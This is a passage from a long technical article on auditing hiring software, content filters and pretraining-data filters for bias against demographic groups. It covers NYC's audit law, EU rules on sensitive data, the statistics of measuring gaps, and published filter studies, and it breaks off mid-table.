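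There is a case for the exemption. If the software had selected one more Native American woman, the group's ratio would have been 0.90, so 0.789 is weak evidence. An auditor who omits a group must still explain why and publish its number of applicants and selection rate. Readers can then calculate the missing ratio, but those who only look for published ratios below 0.8 won't see a problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that real audits often omitted the ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

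The same worked example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. An auditor has to report the number of such people, but not how many of them the software selected. The software could have rejected all 250 without changing any ratio. Applicants who don't identify as male or female may well be among them, as they were in Google's "unknown" category.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these missing people could change a group's impact ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded identity. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between *s* / (*n* + *x*), if the software rejected them all, and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. Dividing both figures by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

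In the city's example, the missing data could put the ratio for women as a whole anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, so it would stay above 0.8 in any case. For Native American women, a smaller group, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84, which makes the figure almost meaningless.

In 83% of the 116 real audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected up to November 2024, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

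### Who complies, and who checks

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of the software meets these criteria.

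Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and some published audits used invented data, including one with scores from a random number generator. The rule allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants, but random scores don't measure how the software treats anyone. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), lists the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the issues that need attention.

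In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

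The law is still in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to inventory their hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Tougher enforcement should produce more and better audits, but they still won't cover age or disability unless the city changes the requirements.

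### Recording identity in order to check for bias

To compare groups, an auditor usually has to know who belongs to them. In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software.

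The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the exception to include organizations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems and models. A forum that licenses a moderation model from another company can now rely on the exception. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

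*Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the law still allows such processing only "when strictly necessary". Organizations must also have appropriate safeguards. The EU's data protection bodies had called for both in January, National Law Review reported, and asked lawmakers to define the scope clearly.

The 2024 version let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's reference to the old provision, Article 10(5), now points to a new Article 4a. An auditor who treats the older conditions as a minimum and then checks Article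 4a is unlikely to make a serious mistake.

The wider permission came before many of the duties it would help with. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same reform delayed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The rules on data quality and bias apply to hiring software from December 2, 2027.

A file that records who is gay or disabled puts those people at risk even when it is legal to keep. It can leak, and a later owner or government may use it for another purpose. The risk is often greatest for the small groups that an audit most needs to examine, because a table showing that a filter blocked two of a town's three transgender users may identify them.

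Several alternatives avoid a permanent record of everyone's identity, though each has gaps. An auditor can submit matched pairs, such as the same profile with "my wife" and with "my husband". This needs no personal data, but it tests only the differences the auditor thought to include. A voluntary survey of a sample of users gives better information about real people, provided an outside body holds the answers and returns only totals. People with the most to fear may not respond, so the auditor should also report the filter's block rate for nonrespondents.

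Guessing identity from names or addresses takes little effort and covers everyone, but it creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to share it. The guesses are sometimes wrong, and the method doesn't work for groups such as nonbinary people, because a name rarely shows that someone is nonbinary.

### A procedure for choosing groups

Suppose a jobs website uses a model to remove fraudulent or abusive profiles, and an auditor wants to know whom it wrongly removes. The auditor could build the list of groups like this:

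1. Start with every category that discrimination law protects where the website operates, even if the local audit law covers fewer. In the United States, that means adding age, disability, religion and pregnancy to sex and race. Include combinations of categories from the start.
2. Read the appeals and complaints, and look for kinds of people who keep winning. Transgender users might often get their profiles restored after the model treats a change of name as fraud. First send some test complaints to make sure they arrive, as the Comptroller's staff did. Then ask community organizations about people who would not complain, such as a teenager who is not out.
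3. Add the dialects and languages that users write in. A model trained mostly on standard American English may misread profiles in African-American English or Nigerian English.
4. Add occupations whose everyday vocabulary sounds sexual, violent or criminal, such as sex educators, pest controllers and nurses who treat addiction.
5. Treat "unknown" as a group and calculate its removal rate. If the records allow it, separate people who declined to answer from people whose answer was not on the form.
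6. Write the list down before looking at any results. Then train a simple model to predict which harmless profiles the filter removes, using all the recorded attributes. Add any subgroup it finds, and check the gap on profiles that played no part in the search.

The order matters because the search in the last step can only combine attributes that somebody has already recorded. If nobody records which dialect a profile uses, the search won't find that the filter removes older speakers of that dialect.

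The list will probably include some groups with too few members for a reliable removal rate. Those groups should stay on the list, with their numbers shown wherever that would not identify anyone. The auditor can still test many of them with matched pairs, because a test profile for a Deaf welder can be created even if no Deaf welders use the website.

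## Measuring the gap

Suppose a filter screens a million harmless messages, and 2% of them come from one group. It blocks 3% of that group's messages and 1% of everyone else's.

| | Harmless messages | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 9,800 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,400 | 1.04% |

If the filter treated the group like everyone else, the overall rate would be 1.00%. An engineer who watches only the overall rate would probably dismiss the extra 0.04 points as noise, even though they represent 400 of the group's messages.

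An auditor can express the gap as a rate ratio (3% ÷ 1% = 3) or as a difference (two percentage points). Either can mislead on its own. A ratio of 3 could also mean 0.03% against 0.01%, and a difference of two points could mean 52% against 50%. Reporting both rates is safest.

The result also depends on whether the auditor counts blocks or passes. This filter blocks 3% of the group's harmless messages and 1% of everyone else's, so the group's block rate is three times as high. The pass rates are 97% and 99%, a ratio of 0.98, which would easily meet the 0.8 minimum of the four-fifths rule used in hiring audits.

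### How many messages to test

Few auditors have a million messages that somebody has already checked. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number they need. With equal samples from the group and from everyone else, it becomes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of harmless messages in each sample, and p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates the auditor expects. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is as large as expected. In the example:

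n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765

If the auditor knows who belongs to the group, 765 messages from the group and 765 from everyone else are enough. If not, the auditor has to collect messages at random and then find out who sent them. Only one message in 50 comes from the group, so the formula for unequal samples gives a total of about 28,750 messages, of which about 575 come from the group. The group's share can be smaller than 765 because the sample contains so many messages from everyone else that the auditor can estimate their rate almost exactly.

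Smaller gaps need much larger samples. Detecting 2% against 1% takes about 2,300 messages per group, three times as many as detecting 3% against 1%. The auditor may also want to show that the gap exceeds some tolerance. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the original example needs about 1,360 messages per group.

Real audits often have far too few people in each group to detect a gap reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), which audited models that predict patients' medical risks, calculated that a test with 500 patients per group would detect a five-point gap only 9% of the time. The median subgroup in its data had 308 patients.

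### Putting a range on a rate

Suppose the auditor tests 765 messages from the group and 765 from everyone else, and the filter blocks 23 of the group's and 8 of the others. The ratio of the two block rates is 2.9, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.4. A sample just large enough to detect a gap gives only a rough estimate of its size.

Each rate needs an interval too. The usual textbook one is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and z is 1.96. It works badly for rates near zero, which most false positive rates are. If the filter blocks none of 60 messages from a small group, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the auditor had proved that the filter never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this:

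[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When a filter blocks 0 of 60 messages from a group, the 95% confidence interval for the group's block rate runs from 0% to 6%. That range includes the true rate of 3%. At that rate, the filter would block none of 60 messages about 16% of the time.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. With fewer than 50 items and rates near 0% or 100%, some textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 60% of the time or less. Wilson intervals came much closer to 95%.

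No formula can make up for a very small sample. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out, for each group size, how extreme a result must be to count as evidence. If a filter usually blocks 1% of messages and the audit has 60 from the group, the filter must block at least three of them, or 5%, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An audit of that size would usually fail to detect a true block rate of 3%.

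### Testing many groups

An auditor who includes combinations of attributes may end up testing 40 groups. If the filter treats them all equally and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The test for each group then uses a level of 0.125% instead of 5%, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.23 and the required sample from 765 messages per group to about 1,600. An auditor who collects messages at random would need about 60,600 to test a group that makes up 2% of them.

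False-discovery control is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their share among the groups the auditor flags. The standard version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the 40 groups from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if none existed. The limit is 1/40 of 5% for the smallest p-value, 2/40 of 5% for the second smallest, and so on. The auditor finds the last group whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that group and all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of flagged groups will be false alarms on average. This procedure suits a first search for groups that deserve a closer look, while Bonferroni is better for an auditor who plans to accuse a company in public.

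Testing many groups can also show that the first explanation was too simple. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) reexamined COMPAS, which predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend and is known for its higher false positive rate among Black defendants. Their method traced much of that gap to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other subgroup under 25.

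Finding no significant gap doesn't prove that there is none, since the audit may have been too small to detect it. An auditor can test for this by planting a gap and checking whether the analysis finds it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) looked for demographic bias in language models' decisions, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. When it planted artificial disparities of 0.10 and 0.50 in the models' triage rankings, its method estimated them at 0.08 and 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish the smaller one from zero. An auditor of the message filter could mark an extra 2% of the group's messages as blocked in a copy of the data, then run the same analysis.

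### Many messages from one author

The calculations so far treat each message as independent evidence. Thirty messages from one author share a dialect and favorite topics, so the filter may block many of them or none. They therefore provide less evidence than thirty messages from different authors. The same is true of paragraphs from one document and repeated answers to one prompt.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1). B is the number of messages per author, and ρ measures how alike the filter's results are within one author's messages, from 0 (no more alike than messages from different authors) to 1 (identical). In one of Anglin's simulations, authors wrote about 30 texts each and ρ was about 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.9. With that design effect, 765 messages give about as much information as 196 independent ones, and the auditor would need nearly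 3,000 to match 765 independent messages. Collecting a few messages from each of many authors is usually better.

Treating related items as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test, in which many questions concerned the same passage. An auditor can also use a bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw authors or documents with all their messages, not single messages. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library that handles related items and corrects for multiple tests.

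### When one group's test set is more toxic

Suppose a filter refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 90% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of the test prompts about one group are toxic, the filter refuses 22% of them (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%). If 60% of the prompts about another group are toxic, it refuses 56%. The filter treats both groups alike, so the 34-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many of the test prompts are toxic.

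Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

P(refusal | adj(C)) = Σₜ P(refusal | C, t) × P(t)

C is the group, and t is the type of prompt, harmless or toxic. P(t) is that type's share of the test set. If the two groups in the example have equal numbers of prompts, then 40% of all prompts are toxic, and the adjusted refusal rate is 39% for both groups (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 90%).

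Al Hasan and Biswas also define a "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap", a group's raw rate minus its adjusted rate. Here it is −17 points for the first group and +17 for the second. Despite its name, the gap measures how far the mix of prompts distorted each group's rate. To see whether the filter treats two groups differently, the auditor should compare their adjusted rates.

Equal adjusted rates can hide unequal treatment. If the filter refused 10% of harmless prompts and 82.5% of toxic ones about a third group, that group's adjusted rate would also be 39%, but the filter would refuse harmless prompts about it twice as often and let through more abuse of it. An audit for unintended exclusion should therefore report the refusal rate for harmless prompts separately.

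Harmless items also differ from one another. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a current Chinese model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. When they compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, the model's excess error for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Much of the raw gap came from reclaimed slurs, which their test set includes for only some groups.

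Wang and Song conclude that the raw gap mostly reflects the contents of the test set. That is right if the question is whether the word "Black" changes the model's decision. But people who use reclaimed slurs among themselves would still lose their posts, and an auditor who reported only the adjusted figure would miss most of that harm.

### Three ways to test a filter

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
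|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Whether a change in the group named or implied changes the decision | How often the problem affects real users |
| Natural traffic | How often the filter blocks the group's real messages | Whether identity, topic or style is the cause |
| Human relabeling of blocked items | Which blocks were mistakes, and what set them off | The false positive rate, or any abuse the filter let through |

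Matched pairs are the most efficient. Suppose the auditor writes 765 pairs, and the filter blocks 23 of the group's versions and 8 of the others, as before. In 7 pairs it blocks both versions. In another 17 it blocks only one, and in 16 of those it blocks the group's version. If the group were irrelevant, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 3,600 audits. Two unrelated samples with the same totals would give much weaker evidence.

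Some models change some of their answers after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, so the result of the gender swap alone isn't good evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. Yang and colleagues did find gender bias when they used the same method on a task that involved guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

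The direction of the changes also matters. A filter that blocks the group's version in ten pairs and the other version in another ten is arbitrary, but it isn't biased against the group. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) separates arbitrariness from bias by also repeating each request, rewording it and changing the order of the options.

Pairs test only what the auditor varies. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) swapped users' names and left writing style and choice of topic for later research. Artificial sentences may also exaggerate the gap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how strongly small language models separated demographic groups internally, and the effect roughly halved when natural paraphrases replaced templates. Filters may behave differently, but a gap measured on templates may not be the same size in real use.

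Natural traffic includes topics, spelling and jokes that an auditor wouldn't think of. Its main weakness is that mistakes about who sent each message shrink the measured gap. Suppose a tool that guesses identity recognizes 90% of the group's messages and wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else's to the group. Because the group is so small, more than half of the messages assigned to it would come from other people. Its measured false positive rate would fall from 3% to 2%, shrinking the gap from threefold to twofold. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes the same effect when researchers guess people's demographics from their names.

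In human relabeling, people read a sample of blocked messages and decide which were harmless. They don't have to read messages that got through, and they can often see at once which word triggered a block. But suppose the filter also correctly blocks 600 harmful messages from the group and 9,800 from everyone else. Half of the blocks on each side are then mistakes, so the reviewers would find no gap, even though the filter blocks the group's harmless messages three times as often as everyone else's. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor also needs to estimate how many harmless messages from each side got through, which requires a random sample of all the messages that got through.

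A sensible order is to first relabel some blocked items to see what seems to trigger the filter, then write matched pairs to test those suspicions, and then use natural traffic to find out how many people are affected.

### Wrong labels and unreliable judges

All these designs depend on somebody correctly deciding which items are harmless. Suppose the filter's true false positive rate is 1% for everyone, but 2% of the group's messages labeled harmless are abusive, and the filter correctly blocks 90% of those. The group's measured rate would be 2.8%, so a few labeling errors would create a nearly threefold gap where none exists. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) warns of this problem in its own tests, because nobody had thoroughly checked the supposedly benign datasets for unsafe items.

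Labeling errors can also hide a gap. If reviewers misread the group's dialect and agree with the filter on 400 of the 600 messages it wrongly blocked, the group's measured rate falls to about 1%, the same as everyone else's. The obvious remedy is to use reviewers who know the dialect.

Chatbot auditors must also decide whether each answer counts as a refusal, and they often leave this to software. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched for phrases such as "I can't" in answers from Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Their search at first recognized only straight apostrophes and missed 20 refusals, all of them about North Koreans. By that count, the model refused prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. When they adjusted the search to recognize curly apostrophes too, the ratio rose to 1.76.

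A language model acting as judge can handle more varied wording, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of one group's harmless requests and 3% of another's. The judge recognizes 95% of refusals (its sensitivity) and 98% of other answers (its specificity). It would report refusal rates of 2.9% and 4.8%, which shrinks the ratio from 3 to 1.6. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

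true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the 1% and 3%. The auditor must estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labeled examples, and the final confidence interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction can distort the comparison between groups if the judge is less accurate for one of them. Suppose the chatbot refuses 1% of both groups' requests, but the judge's specificity is 98% for one group and 96% for the other. If the auditor assumes 98% for both, the corrected rates are 1% and 3.1%, a false threefold gap. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models' accuracy and found that, in one subject, using the same correction for both made the better model look worse. A judge's accuracy could realistically differ between groups, since *When Noise Fabricates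 Bias* (2026) found that language-model judges overestimate bias in text with typos and informal spelling. Auditors should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for each group and dialect.

Testing more messages does not remove the error from relying on a particular judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed safety ratings of 141 answers from late-2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty in the average rating. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the margin of error by about half, at nine times the cost.

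Extra judges matter more for identifying harmful answers than for identifying refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but much less on which answers were harmful. An auditor with little money could use one judge for refusals, check its results by hand for each group, and spend the rest of the budget on having people read the answers that might be harmful.

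## Auditing filters on training data

People rarely complain about pretraining filters, because a discarded web page stays online and its author can't tell that it was left out of a language model's training data. Auditors therefore have no appeals to count, but they can often get the unfiltered text. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, so anyone with a copy of the filter can run it on the same kind of text and see which pages it removes.

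The audit has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of documents from before the filter, and run the filter on it at the developer's own threshold. Count in the unit that the filter removes. If 1% of sentences contain a blocklisted word, and those words fall at random, a filter that deletes whole pages will delete about a third of 40-sentence pages.
2. Work out whom each document mentions, or who wrote it. The two can come apart. A page attacking transgender people mentions them, while a transgender woman's recipe blog may never bring the subject up.
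3. Compare the share of each group's documents that the filter removes. The denominator must include the documents that no filter flagged.
4. Have people read random samples of what the filter removed and what it kept, separately for each group.

The last step takes the most labor, and most published audits have skimped on it.

### The word list behind C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a cleaned-up copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google used it to train T5, an influential language model. One cleaning step deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a blocklist originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus made with and without the list.

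The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%), which contained 21% of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of American dialects to estimate who had written the pages. Other researchers had trained the model on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census figures on race.

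| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The rate ratio between the first and last rows is 6.8. Some of that difference could be circular, because the dialect model and the blocklist both rely on the same words. If a blocklisted swear word is more common in tweets from mostly Black neighborhoods, a page that contains it is more likely to be labeled "African-American English" and is certain to be deleted. An auditor could check for this by removing the blocklisted words from the text before running the dialect model.

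The blocklist also isn't the main reason the dialect is so rare in C4. Pages in African-American English make up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the 42% it removed would raise that only to about 0.11%. Other cleaning steps may have removed more, and the dialect model may miss the dialect in ordinary web pages.

For sexual orientation, Dodge and colleagues published association scores rather than removal rates. A term's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the list's removal rate for pages containing that term and its removal rate for all pages. Of the identity terms they tried, "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" scored highest. Since "heterosexual" is among them, the list seems to have removed pages at least partly for discussing sexuality, whoever they were about.

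They also read samples of 50 deleted pages. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and of those mentioning "gay", 36%. So most of these deletions were arguably what the list was for. It doesn't follow that harmless pages about lesbians did well. The false positive rate depends on three numbers:

false positive rate = *rh* ÷ [*rh* + (1 − *r*)*k*]

Here *r* is the share of the group's pages that the filter removes, *h* is the harmless share of the removed pages, and *k* is the harmless share of the kept pages. Suppose the list removes 40% of pages about lesbians and 5% of pages about nurses, and that 95% of the kept pages are harmless in both cases. If 22% of the removed pages about lesbians are harmless, the list deletes 13% of all harmless pages about them. If 70% of the removed pages about nurses are harmless, it deletes only 4% of all harmless pages about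 them. A reviewer who saw only the removed pages would wrongly think that the list excludes nurses more.

A language model processes text in chunks, and T5's developers chose its English chunks from the cleaned corpus. Filtering with the list had removed the word "sex" from that corpus, so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Filtering pictures

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with images in 2022. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, the company built classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set them to catch nearly all such pictures, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget what it has learned. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

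OpenAI then trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered ones, which few auditors can afford to do. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. A change in the captions may explain this, because filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

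Its fix was to make the surviving images count for more. OpenAI's illustration starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. If the filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats remain, so each dog should count double in training. For real images, nobody has to name the categories. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image this weight:

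weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because it wanted to find broad kinds of image that the filter had made less common, and a strong classifier could have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

After re-weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had looked biased. But re-weighting can only adjust the weight of images the filter kept. If the filter deletes every photo of breastfeeding, extra weight on photos of women in offices will restore the frequency of the word "woman" but not the missing photos. Re-weighting also aims only to match the original collection, in which CEOs were already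 mostly men.

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, partly to keep more images of women in the training data.

A filter that only checks how well captions match images can still remove a group's images. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. The filter kept the best-matching 30% of DataComp, a public collection of web images. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content.

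Hong and colleagues also ran face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept the 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces that the software labeled male outnumbered those it labeled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterward. Female faces passed the filter more often than male ones under age 20, but less often above it, so an audit by gender alone would have missed that the filter disproportionately excluded young men.

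These labels are guesses about appearance, and the software can't recognize nonbinary people at all. Hong and colleagues dropped the keywords "black" and "white" because captions containing them were mostly about clothes. They also don't claim that CLIP reacts to identity itself, since some groups' pictures may come from websites that write worse captions. A developer deciding whether to use the filter faces the same loss in either case, but the fix would depend on the cause.

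Material that the developers wanted to remove also got through. Although DataComp had already applied a filter for sexual material, Hong and colleagues estimated that about 130 million of its 12.8 billion image-caption pairs came from websites that an outside service classed as pornographic, violent or extremist.

### Asking websites who wrote them

What people write about themselves is a better guide to who wrote a page than dialect, which is only a rough one. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected "about" pages from 10.3 million websites, extracted the writers' occupations and countries, and ran ten common filters on another page from each site. Some filters scored "quality", usually by similarity to a favored source such as Wikipedia, and the others checked whether a page was in English.

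The quality filters mostly favored certain subjects. With a filter modeled on GPT-3's, a developer who discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would lose a third of home inspectors' pages. Pages by correspondents and game developers did best under the same filter. Nobody designed it to judge occupations, but it favors text that reads like an encyclopedia, and home inspectors' websites don't read much like one.

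The language filters could exclude people writing in English. One of them, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained product or place names that CLD2 didn't recognize as English, and others had the same text in two languages. Asian websites scored lowest on all the language filters even after Lucy and colleagues accounted for differences in topic. Their sample probably understates the problem, because it left out pages that another language filter had already scored as unlikely to be English.

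This method finds only what people choose to disclose. Lucy and colleagues didn't compare races or genders, because few "about" pages state them. They found only around 21 websites whose authors mainly used newer pronouns such as "xe". They also point out that some authors would be glad if a filter kept their work out of a language model's training data.

### Filters that pull in opposite directions

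In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters and found that the filters don't all hurt the same people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, found the names of people, and looked those people up in a database built from Wikidata, the structured-data companion to Wikipedia. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. "Postcolonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

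| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
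| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter (web pages linked from Reddit) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list, which Google used on C4, removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, and two of the classifiers removed them at least three times as often. Both quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women.

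Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. The figures support this for the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check, but Perspective's gap between Western women and Western men is 0.02 percentage points, or about four mentions per sample.

The quality filters changed the sample far more. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The Shutterstock list would reduce that share to 21.2%, while the stricter quality filter would raise it to 24.7% but also delete about 9,000 mentions of women. A developer who reported only the final share could truthfully say that filtering had improved the balance without disclosing those deletions.

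Some of the gap between women and men comes from pornography. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations in the sample. A filter for sexual content is meant to remove such pages, though people can disagree about whether language models should be trained on more of them. Other matches make less sense. The Hatebase list is supposed to catch slurs, yet one of its five most frequent matches was "married to". The most frequent match on the Shutterstock list was "dick", which is also a man's name, so the list may have removed some pages about men with that name.

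The quality filters could not replace the word lists and classifiers. The stricter quality filter discarded 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those that the word lists and classifiers flagged as harmful.

The test counts only people notable enough for a Wikidata entry, so it can't show what happens to pages about other people, such as somebody's lesbian aunt.

### An audit of four filters and three guard models

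*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested more groups and added guard models. The researchers took about 103,000 documents from the same Common Crawl snapshot and found sentences that mentioned people of particular genders or nationalities. They then ran four pretraining filters: the two word lists from the earlier study, the FastText classifier that helped clean a public corpus called Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

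The guard models were MD-Judge and Meta's Llama Guard 3, both from 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025. Each received the web sentence as though a user had typed it into a chatbot.

| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
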